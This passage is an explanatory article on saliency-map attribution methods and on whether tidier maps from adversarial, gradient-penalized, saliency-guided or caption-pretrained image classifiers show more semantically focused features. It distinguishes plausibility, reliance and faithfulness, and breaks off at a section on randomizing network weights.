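# Can saliency maps show that a training method gives an image classifier more semantically focused features?

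## What is a saliency map, and what does "semantically focused" mean?

A saliency map is an image that gives each pixel of an input a score for its importance to a classifier's output. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and picks one label from a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap beside the original picture, bright where the scores are high. (Vision scientists use the same term for a map of where people look first in a scene, which is a separate subject.)

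Such a network has millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own, so researchers use pictures of "where the network looks" to inspect single predictions and to compare networks. To make a comparison, they train one network in the ordinary way and another by the method under study, then compute maps for both on the same photographs. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, the bright pixels in the second network's map are mostly on the dog, while those in the first network's map are scattered over the lawn. Researchers often conclude from such results that the new training method gives "more semantically focused" features, where a feature is any pattern in an image to which the network responds. Whether that follows depends on what the map computes and what "semantically focused" means.

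### The input gradient

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. We write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$, where $x$ is the list of all pixel values. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, but saliency methods usually start from the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason while describing a related technique. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

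Their saliency map is the simplest one. It shows the input gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The argument for it begins with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of $S_c$ with respect to the pixel values. Backpropagation, the procedure used to get derivatives during training, computes all of them in a single pass. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute derivatives.

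The gradient at a pixel measures only how much the logit would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to fall on the object. This is a guess about networks and photographs that doesn't follow from the definition of a derivative.

Raw gradient maps look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) called the maps' match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". They also found that plotting choices matter a good deal. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones. A few pixels have derivatives far above the rest, so a map can come out almost entirely black unless the scores are capped at about the 99th percentile. Some of the difference between a tidy map and a messy one can therefore come from the plotting.

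### Five other attribution methods

An attribution method is any procedure that computes such scores from a network and an input. Comparisons of training methods repeatedly use five others, each of which measures something different.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. If black is coded as zero, a pixel's product estimates how much the logit would change if that pixel were black. The multiplication makes maps sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warned that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge there can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. With black coded as zero,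 a black ball on a white background also always has a product of zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

**Integrated gradients** deals with a blind spot of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of these networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the function rises from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ it has gone flat, so the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit for the rise. The remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and average the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

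$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The method thus divides the difference between the logit at the input and the logit at the baseline among the pixels.

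These answers can differ even for an input with two pixels. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $x = (0.1, 2)$, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, so pixel 1 ranks first. Gradient times input is $(0.3, 2)$, so pixel 2 ranks first. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives $(0.3, 2)$, because the gradient is constant along the path, and the two scores sum to $f(x) - f(0) = 2.3$. Both rankings are valid, because a small change to pixel 1 affects the output more than the same change to pixel 2, while pixel 2 contributes most of the current output.

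The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients splits the credit equally between the two inputs, but with $(1, 0)$ it gives all the credit to the second. They conclude that when two methods make such choices differently, their disagreement reflects the choices and is not evidence about the model. Axioms don't entirely remove the choice. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the unique method with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Their own four sets of axioms single out integrated gradients only within a specified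 class of methods.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad estimates how sensitive the logit is to each pixel on average across the neighbourhood of this image. It averages because a function can be nearly smooth while its derivative varies widely. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the straight line $x$, but its derivative swings between $-9$ and $11$. Averaging the derivative over a small neighbourhood brings it back to about 1. Smilkov and colleagues found such swings in a real network when they followed one pixel's derivatives along a short line of images that all look alike to a person. They settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range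 and saw little gain beyond 50 samples, but they judged both by eye because they had no ground truth. Sarpong and Commey add that the signed average estimates the true gradient of a blurred version of the network. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions.

**Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the way forward. The guided version also requires the returning signal to be positive. With $h$ for the ReLU's input and $R$ for the signal arriving from above, the signal it passes down is

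$$R_{\text{down}} = \mathbf{1}[h > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0] \cdot R$$

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel shows up in guided backpropagation only if some path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output. The map therefore shows roughly which pixels offer positive evidence at every stage. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ but guided backpropagation returns $(1, 0)$, although the second input affects the output as strongly as the first. The rule leaves many more pixels at zero than the gradient does, so the maps are clean by construction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that these maps hardly changed when they randomised the network's weights.

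**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the pixels and works on the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records, in one grid per filter, where each pattern occurs. Call the grid for filter $k$ its feature map $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the logit over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, then adds up the grids with those weights and discards negative totals:

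$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM is meant to show which regions contain patterns that raise the score for this class. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph. A Grad-CAM map therefore consists of soft blobs whatever the network relies on, and it cannot show the pixel-level speckle that makes a gradient map look untidy.

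### Standard and adversarial training

The training methods in these comparisons differ in what they ask of the network. Standard training fits it to labelled images, either unaltered or with ordinary augmentations such as flips and crops. It looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ L(\theta; x, y) \big]$$

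Adversarial training fits the network to images altered, within a fixed limit, so as to raise the loss most:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker who knows the network and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the picture. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even the attacked picture gets the right label. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm usually approximates it by taking several small steps that change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it trims the perturbation back to the permitted size. After the last step, it updates the weights on the altered image. The steps follow the input gradient of the loss, so adversarial training acts directly on a quantity closely related to the one that the simplest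 saliency map displays.

The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed $\epsilon$, so the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 lets every value change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. An $\ell_2$ budget of 3 lets every value change by about two steps, or lets nine values change from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same. Two networks described as adversarially trained can therefore have been trained against quite different attacks.

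### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a training method gave "more semantically focused features" may mean that the saliency maps look like the object, that the predictions depend on the object, or that units inside the network respond to meaningful concepts. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A saliency map's *plausibility* is how well it matches what a person would expect to matter. Researchers assess it with human ratings, or by measuring the map's overlap with outlines that people have drawn around the objects. Much of the praise for attribution methods is about plausibility. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends SmoothGrad maps as "more aligned with human expectations and more interpretable". Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into bounding boxes for an object-finding contest. Their boxes missed the object in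 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, had trained on object locations. A respectable score on such a test shows that the bright pixels tend to fall on the object, but not that they should. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf it was on. An object's surroundings can carry real information about it, so a map confined to the butterfly might have left out something the network used.

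A better-looking saliency map can also be less informative. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 people maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. Participants answered correctly 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53.33% of the time with deconvolution, an older method whose maps the researchers found less pleasing to look at.

*Reliance* is how far a network's prediction depends on a region or feature. It is measured by changing that region or feature and observing the prediction. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering parts of a scene. Planting a feature gives a cleaner test. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained two small networks to tell cats from automobiles, with 300 training images of each. For one network, he added a white square of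 5 by 5 pixels to the corner of every automobile image. The square is a spurious feature, one that goes with a label in the data without being part of what the label means. The network trained without the square scored 86.5% on clean test images and 83.5% with the square present. The network trained with it scored 63.0% on clean images and 98.0% with the square present. This 35-point gap shows that the second network relies on the square, and measuring it didn't require a saliency map.

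To support the claim about units, researchers have to examine individual units or groups of units inside the network and find out what activates them. Network dissection is one way to do this. According to *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019), its inventors assembled 63,305 images in which every pixel was labeled with a meaning, and ran them through a trained network. Researchers can then check whether a unit is active mainly on pixels that belong to wheels, for example.

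A saliency map is direct evidence only about plausibility, which a person judges by comparing the map with what they expect. Using the map as evidence of reliance requires assuming that the scores track what would happen if the pixels changed. Drawing conclusions about the units is harder still, and for several methods the map provably can't support them on its own. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions, whatever their internal workings. Their maps would be identical even if one network had clear wheel detectors and the other had units that no one could interpret. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do depend on the internals, but neither identifies the concept a unit responds to.

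### Faithfulness, and three causes of a tidier map

To infer from a saliency map what a network relies on, we need the map to be *faithful*, meaning that it represents this reliance accurately. A plain gradient is always correct as a derivative, but its faithfulness has to be tested empirically, because it measures the effect of vanishingly small changes to the input, while reliance concerns changes large enough to remove or replace a feature.

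Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking patches of 2,510 photographs, recording how much each mask changed the class score, and computing the rank correlation between those changes and the map. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, where 1 is perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, and on this test it was, but its correlation was still weak. The test is also flawed because a photograph with a patch missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who raised this problem, could think of no experiment that would separate the effects of masking from faults in the network or the attribution method. Selvaraju and colleagues also thought that faithfulness and ease of interpretation usually trade off against each other and, if so, a map's tidiness is a poor sign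 of its accuracy.

Suppose two networks were trained differently, and the same saliency method with the same settings produces a tidier map for one than for the other. The difference has three possible causes.

- **The network relies on different pixels.** The standard network used the lawn as well as the dog, and the new one uses mainly the dog. This is the reading that people usually have in mind when they speak of better features.
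- **The map reports the same reliance more accurately.** Both networks depended on the dog all along, but rapid swings in the first network's derivatives scattered bright pixels over the lawn.
- **Training changed the shape of the gradient.** The derivatives have become smoother, say, or now cluster along edges, while the network relies on the same regions as before and the map is no better a guide to them.

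Any difference between two gradient maps is a difference between two gradients, whatever caused it. The last cause is distinct because the new map matches what the network relies on no more closely than the old one did. The causes can also act together. For example, a network might depend a little less on the lawn, while smoother derivatives account for most of the tidiness of its new map.

An early result shows how little can be learned from saliency maps alone. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to the training images, a common way to make networks less brittle, and found that the resulting networks gave sharper maps. Combining this training with SmoothGrad sharpened the maps further. They suspected that noisy gradients had caused the noisy maps, but acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes. Their experiment can't rule out that the training changed what the networks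 relied on, because they did not measure it. To measure it, they would have had to alter the object and the background separately and record how much each network's predictions changed. Comparing those measurements with the maps would then test whether the maps had become more accurate. If the networks relied on the same things as before and the maps matched the measurements no better, the remaining explanation would be the shape of the gradient.

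## What evidence from saliency maps has been offered for better features?

The case for comparing networks by their saliency maps begins with an objection to methods such as SmoothGrad, which average away noise in the gradient. A noisy gradient means the network's output really is sensitive to pixels all over the background, so averaging may hide a fault in the network. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) made this objection in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* and proposed changing the network instead of the map. They pointed out that attackers use the same raw gradients to find the small changes that fool a classifier. A network trained to have smooth gradients with few extreme values should therefore be harder to fool and easier to interpret.

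### Penalizing the input gradient

Their training method goes back to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". It adds to the usual loss a penalty on the size of that loss's own input gradient:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[ L(\theta; x_n, y_n) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_x L(\theta; x_n, y_n) \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty squares each derivative, one derivative of 10 adds as much to it as a hundred derivatives of 1, so training most strongly discourages extreme values.

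Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers and printed letters. Their evidence about the gradients themselves is a figure in which the penalized networks' gradients look smoother and make more sense as a guide to which changes would make the network more certain. The researchers wrote that they "cannot make any quantitative claims" about this difference. Networks trained with their version of adversarial training had gradients that looked only slightly more interpretable than those of ordinary networks.

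They collected numbers in a pilot study of altered images. They changed images until each network gave a chosen wrong label, then asked 11 people what the altered images showed. People also named the wrong digit as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the digits altered to fool the penalized network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. The gap was smaller for house numbers, at 46.3% against 40.0%. The penalized network also did better on a looser measure, which counted a network's mistake as reasonable if people found the wrong label plausible or could not recognise the image at all, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

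This study gives limited evidence about reliance, because it changed the input and observed the prediction. It suggests that the changes needed to fool the penalized network more often looked to people like a change of digit, but it didn't measure which parts of an unaltered image the network used. Ross and Doshi-Velez inferred from changes in the decision boundaries that their networks predict for "qualitatively different (and perhaps better) reasons". The gradient pictures support only the claim of plausibility, because the penalty acts directly on the gradient and would be expected to make the pictures smoother even if the network still used the same pixels.

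### Gradients that follow edges

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made a similar case for adversarial training in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. An adversarially trained network has to label an image correctly under any change within the attacker's perturbation budget, so its output can't depend much on changes of that size. People are insensitive to such small changes too, so Tsipras and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks should be closer to human vision than standard ones.

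They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for adversarially trained and standard networks, using handwritten digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and a version of ImageNet regrouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person can see, while those of the standard networks looked like noise. The researchers applied no smoothing, although for the colour photographs they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest. They also showed ten randomly chosen samples, which gives some protection against selecting the most favourable maps. But they gave no ratings, overlap scores or masking results for the gradients, and they called these experiments "only exploratory".

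The reported numbers measure accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the standard network correctly classified 92.20% of unaltered images and 0.08% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 86.54% of unaltered images and 57.79% of attacked ones. These results are good evidence that the two networks respond differently to small perturbations, but they don't show whether the difference lies in how the networks use the object or the background.

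A second set of pictures shows adversarial examples perturbed far more than those used in training, for example by an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 rather than 1. Following an adversarially trained network's gradient that far often produced an image resembling another class, while following a standard network's gradient produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original.

Tsipras and colleagues also argued mathematically that a classifier's reliance on its inputs can itself change. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong input equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak inputs follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

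Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$. A single weak input is almost useless, but the average of all the weak inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is four standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the label more than 99.99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.08, the mean of the average moves from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, and a classifier that uses the average is almost always wrong. The strong input is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.08 can't change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier, standard training makes the classifier rely heavily on the weak inputs, while adversarial training gives them zero weight. The adversarially trained classifier is then right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

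The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so in this example the saliency map shrinks from thousands of inputs to one because the classifier relies on fewer inputs. The researchers saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers they trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, where adversarial training removed the weight from weakly correlated pixels.

This argument supports reading tidier maps as a change in reliance, but it doesn't show that the features are "semantically focused". The strong input in the example need not be part of the object. It could be a lawn, if a lawn lay behind nearly every dog and few other animals. For deep networks on photographs, the gradient pictures support plausibility, but the claim about reliance needs tests like those Zhang and Zhu later ran on shape. Tsipras and colleagues also wrote of better "representations", a claim about internal features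 that input gradients can't establish.

### Training on the gradient ranking

In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo used saliency maps during training, for each batch of images. They reasoned that if gradients faithfully describe a network's predictions, irrelevant pixels should have gradients near zero.

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel.
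2. Rank the pixels by gradient and select the lowest $k$.
3. Replace those pixels with random values from the range of their colour channel, which gives a masked image $\tilde{x}$.
4. Run the network on both the original and the masked image.
5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the usual loss and a penalty for any difference between the two outputs.

With $f(x)$ for the network's list of class probabilities, the sum is

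$$L(\theta; x, y) + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( f(x) \,\|\, f(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 and masked half of the pixel values, or 392 of the 784 in a 28 by 28 digit.

Accuracy changed little, from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.6% to 96.9% on a data set of 260 bird species. In the example maps from the new networks, the bright pixels were mostly on the object and the background was mostly dark. Across each data set, the gradients clustered around zero with a few values far away, which Ismail and colleagues took as a sign that the network could distinguish informative pixels from uninformative ones.

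The method uses gradients both to choose which pixels training will make unimportant and to evaluate the trained network. A cluster of gradient values near zero therefore shows that the training did what it was designed to do. The procedure also has no information about where the object is. If a network ranks the lawn above the dog early in training, the procedure keeps the lawn and scrambles the dog. Training can therefore concentrate the network's reliance on certain pixels, but those pixels may not belong to the object.

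Ismail and colleagues ran one test on images that went beyond how the maps look. They ranked the pixels of MNIST digits by saliency, turned the highest-ranked ones black step by step, and recorded the network's accuracy. The area under the resulting curve was 3,360.4 for standard training and 1,817.6 for saliency guided training, where a smaller area means accuracy fell faster. They confined the test to MNIST, where black is the natural background, to avoid the usual problem that masked images are unlike the training data. They also tried two common alternatives, replacing the removed pixels with the average pixel value and retraining the network on the altered images, and neither gave the same curve as black pixels did.

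Even on MNIST, a faster fall, and so a smaller area, may mean either that the map is more accurate or that the network relies on fewer pixels, which the training directly encourages. For example, suppose two networks' maps both rank the pixels perfectly, but one network's decision depends on 10 pixels and the other's on 100. Blacking out the top 10 will ruin the first network's decision and hardly affect the second's.

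Their tests on artificial time series come closer to separating the two, because the researchers chose where to place the informative inputs. With the plain gradient, saliency guided training raised a precision score from 0.106 to 0.168 above a random ranking for one convolutional design. For transformers, the score fell from 0.054 below random to 0.062 below. Any gain in faithfulness thus depended on the type of network.

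The work uses pictures to show that its saliency maps for photographs look plausible. For digits, it offers some evidence that the new network's predictions may depend on fewer pixels. It does not test the network's internal features.

Later work explicitly trained networks to produce maps with a chosen appearance. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, designed attacks so that training against them would produce gradient maps with few bright pixels, or with the bright pixels in connected patches. Another version pulled the maps towards records of where human experts had looked. If a network trained this way gives a map resembling an expert's gaze, the training has made its maps plausible, but the resemblance doesn't show that the network uses what the expert used.

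### Sparsity in numbers, and the Gini index

The pictures of 2017 and 2018 left "tidy" undefined. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proposed to measure it with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It is high when a few pixels hold most of a map's total score. To compute it for a map with $d$ pixels, take the absolute values of the scores and sort them from smallest to largest, so that $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest:

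$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\sum_j \phi_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

The Gini index $G$ is 0 when every pixel has the same score and $1 - 1/d$, which is almost 1 for a photograph, when one pixel has the entire score. If a fraction $q$ of the pixels share the score equally and the rest have none, $G = 1 - q$. A map with a Gini index of 0.7 is therefore as concentrated as one whose score is spread evenly over 30% of the pixels.

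A saliency map's Gini index doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so shuffling the pixels leaves it unchanged. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, a map with all its brightness on the lawn can score as high as one with all its brightness on the dog. The index measures sparsity, which people often like in a map, but it doesn't measure whether the map focuses on the object.

### Three training regimes compared

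Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi published a more systematic comparison, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, in March 2026. They used three data sets, each with ten classes: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a subset of ImageNet). On each, they trained one network in the ordinary way, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps near the start of the network with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result back to the original feature maps.

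The researchers motivated the block with a calculation for a one-layer network, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth curve. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\, w$, so the gradients at two nearby images differ by at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

The less the curve $H$ bends, the less the map changes. But in this network, every image gets the same map $w$, multiplied by a different number, so the bound is about the gradient's size and can't explain why the pattern of bright pixels would move or become more object-shaped.

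Bhusal and colleagues computed each measure on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly, so that wrong predictions would not distort the comparison. One measure, relative output stability, uses slightly altered images that keep the same predicted label. It is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, so lower is better. The faithfulness measure, ROAD, removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and records how far performance falls. A higher score means a larger fall. The results for the plain gradient follow.

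| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Output instability (lower is better) | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
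| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three data sets, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10 the Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, which is like going from an even spread over 51% of the pixels to one over 32%. On ImageNette, which has the most detailed photographs, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. With integrated gradients, the index also rose more on CIFAR-10 (0.61 to 0.71) than on ImageNette (0.63 to 0.66). The difference may be partly due to the perturbation budgets, because Bhusal and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but 1/255, about 25 times smaller, for ImageNette.

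Adversarial training worsened output stability in every case, for example from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, and the smoothing block recovered some of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues present this as a trade-off between sparse maps and stable ones. However, the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, and adversarial training is meant to make those outputs change less when the image changes slightly. The ratio can therefore rise even if the map changes no more than before. On a different test, which added random noise to the image and compared the two maps directly, adversarial training made the maps more stable.

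Sparsity and faithfulness did not consistently improve together. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained network's maps were much sparser than the standard network's, but its ROAD score was slightly lower, at 0.21 against 0.22. On ImageNette, the smoothing block raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19 with almost no change in sparsity. Adversarial training improved both measures only on CIFAR-10. A higher score may also mean that a network's predictions are easier to disrupt, as with the digits that Ismail and colleagues blacked out.

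The choice of images also limits the comparison. The smoothed network classified only 66.6% of ImageNette's test images correctly, so the sample of 1,000 can represent at most two thirds of that test set, presumably the easier part.

### What 65 people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues then asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps. Each student saw one map per network for each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in random order. The students didn't know which network a map came from. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether they trusted the classification based on the map.

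The average rating for sufficient information was 2.08 for the standard network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. For trust, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's as the most comprehensible, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. Students described the standard network's maps as too noisy, and some complained that the adversarially trained network's maps missed structure around the object.

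The differences are large, and they are much better evidence of plausibility than a figure with a few examples. But the students could not check whether a map was right. They did not have to predict what a network would do if part of the image changed, or to spot a network that used the wrong evidence. They also trusted the standard network's maps least, even though that network was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two on ordinary images in both data sets. It was far less accurate on attacked images, but the students were not judging attacks.

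The ratings and the Gini index therefore support plausibility. The ROAD scores are mixed evidence about faithfulness, and none of the measurements separates reliance on the object from reliance on its background. Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion was about the quality of explanations. They displayed a few feature maps to show the effect of the smoothing but did not test internal features.

### Captions against class labels

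Kibria and Lafond asked in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (October 2026) whether learning to describe pictures gives a network better features than learning to label them. They used CUB-200, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People had outlined the bird in each photograph and marked up to 15 parts, such as the beak and tail, so the researchers could score saliency maps against these annotations.

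Both networks started as the same vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here a 14 by 14 grid, and each layer mixes information between patches according to numbers called attention weights. In the first stage, one network learned to name the bird's species, and the other learned to produce captions using a mostly frozen language model. The captions described the bird's appearance without mentioning its species or the background. In the second stage, both networks trained on species labels for the same number of rounds. They ended with similar accuracy, 85.66% for the network first trained on labels and 84.73% for the one first trained on captions.

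The maps came from attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output, and from a version that also uses the gradient of the class score. On the gradient-weighted maps, the background's share of the total score was 68.5% with label training and 61.4% with caption training. The ratio of the average score around the marked parts to the average over the rest of the bird rose from 1.13 to 1.22. Plain rollout showed shifts in the same direction. The background share also fell in a second experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. With a larger transformer, the background share under plain rollout fell only from 68.7% to 68.0%.

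These figures quantify the claim of plausibility and show that the effect is modest. Even in the caption-trained network, most of the map's score lay outside the bird. The tests cover 8,646 pairs of maps from only three training runs of each kind, so the very small p-values are stronger evidence about these particular networks than about caption training in general.

Kibria and Lafond also masked patches in order of saliency. When they masked the highest-scoring patches first, the caption-trained network lost confidence faster, which they took as a sign that it depends more strongly on a small set of meaningful regions. But it also lost confidence faster when they masked the lowest-scoring patches first. A network that is more sensitive to any missing patch would produce both results. Masking patches at random would help distinguish these explanations.

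The researchers advised caution in reading the example maps because of the "non-causal nature of saliency methods", and said that their conclusions rest mainly on the measurements. But the background share is also computed from saliency maps. Averaging over thousands of maps reduces the influence of unusual images, but the resulting score still doesn't measure what the network uses. The researchers nevertheless describe the caption-trained network as less reliant on the background. They could have tested this directly by using the outlines in CUB-200 to replace the background of each photograph, then recording how often each network's prediction changed. Without that test, the study supports plausibility, offers ambiguous evidence about reliance, and leaves open whether captions changed what the network's internal features represent.

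## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

Comparing two networks by their saliency maps makes sense only if the maps depend on what the networks have learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing its maps again. The randomized network has the same layers, but its predictions are guesses. If a saliency method gives both networks the same map for a photo of a dog, the map's resemblance to the dog can't be a result of training.

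### Randomizing the weights

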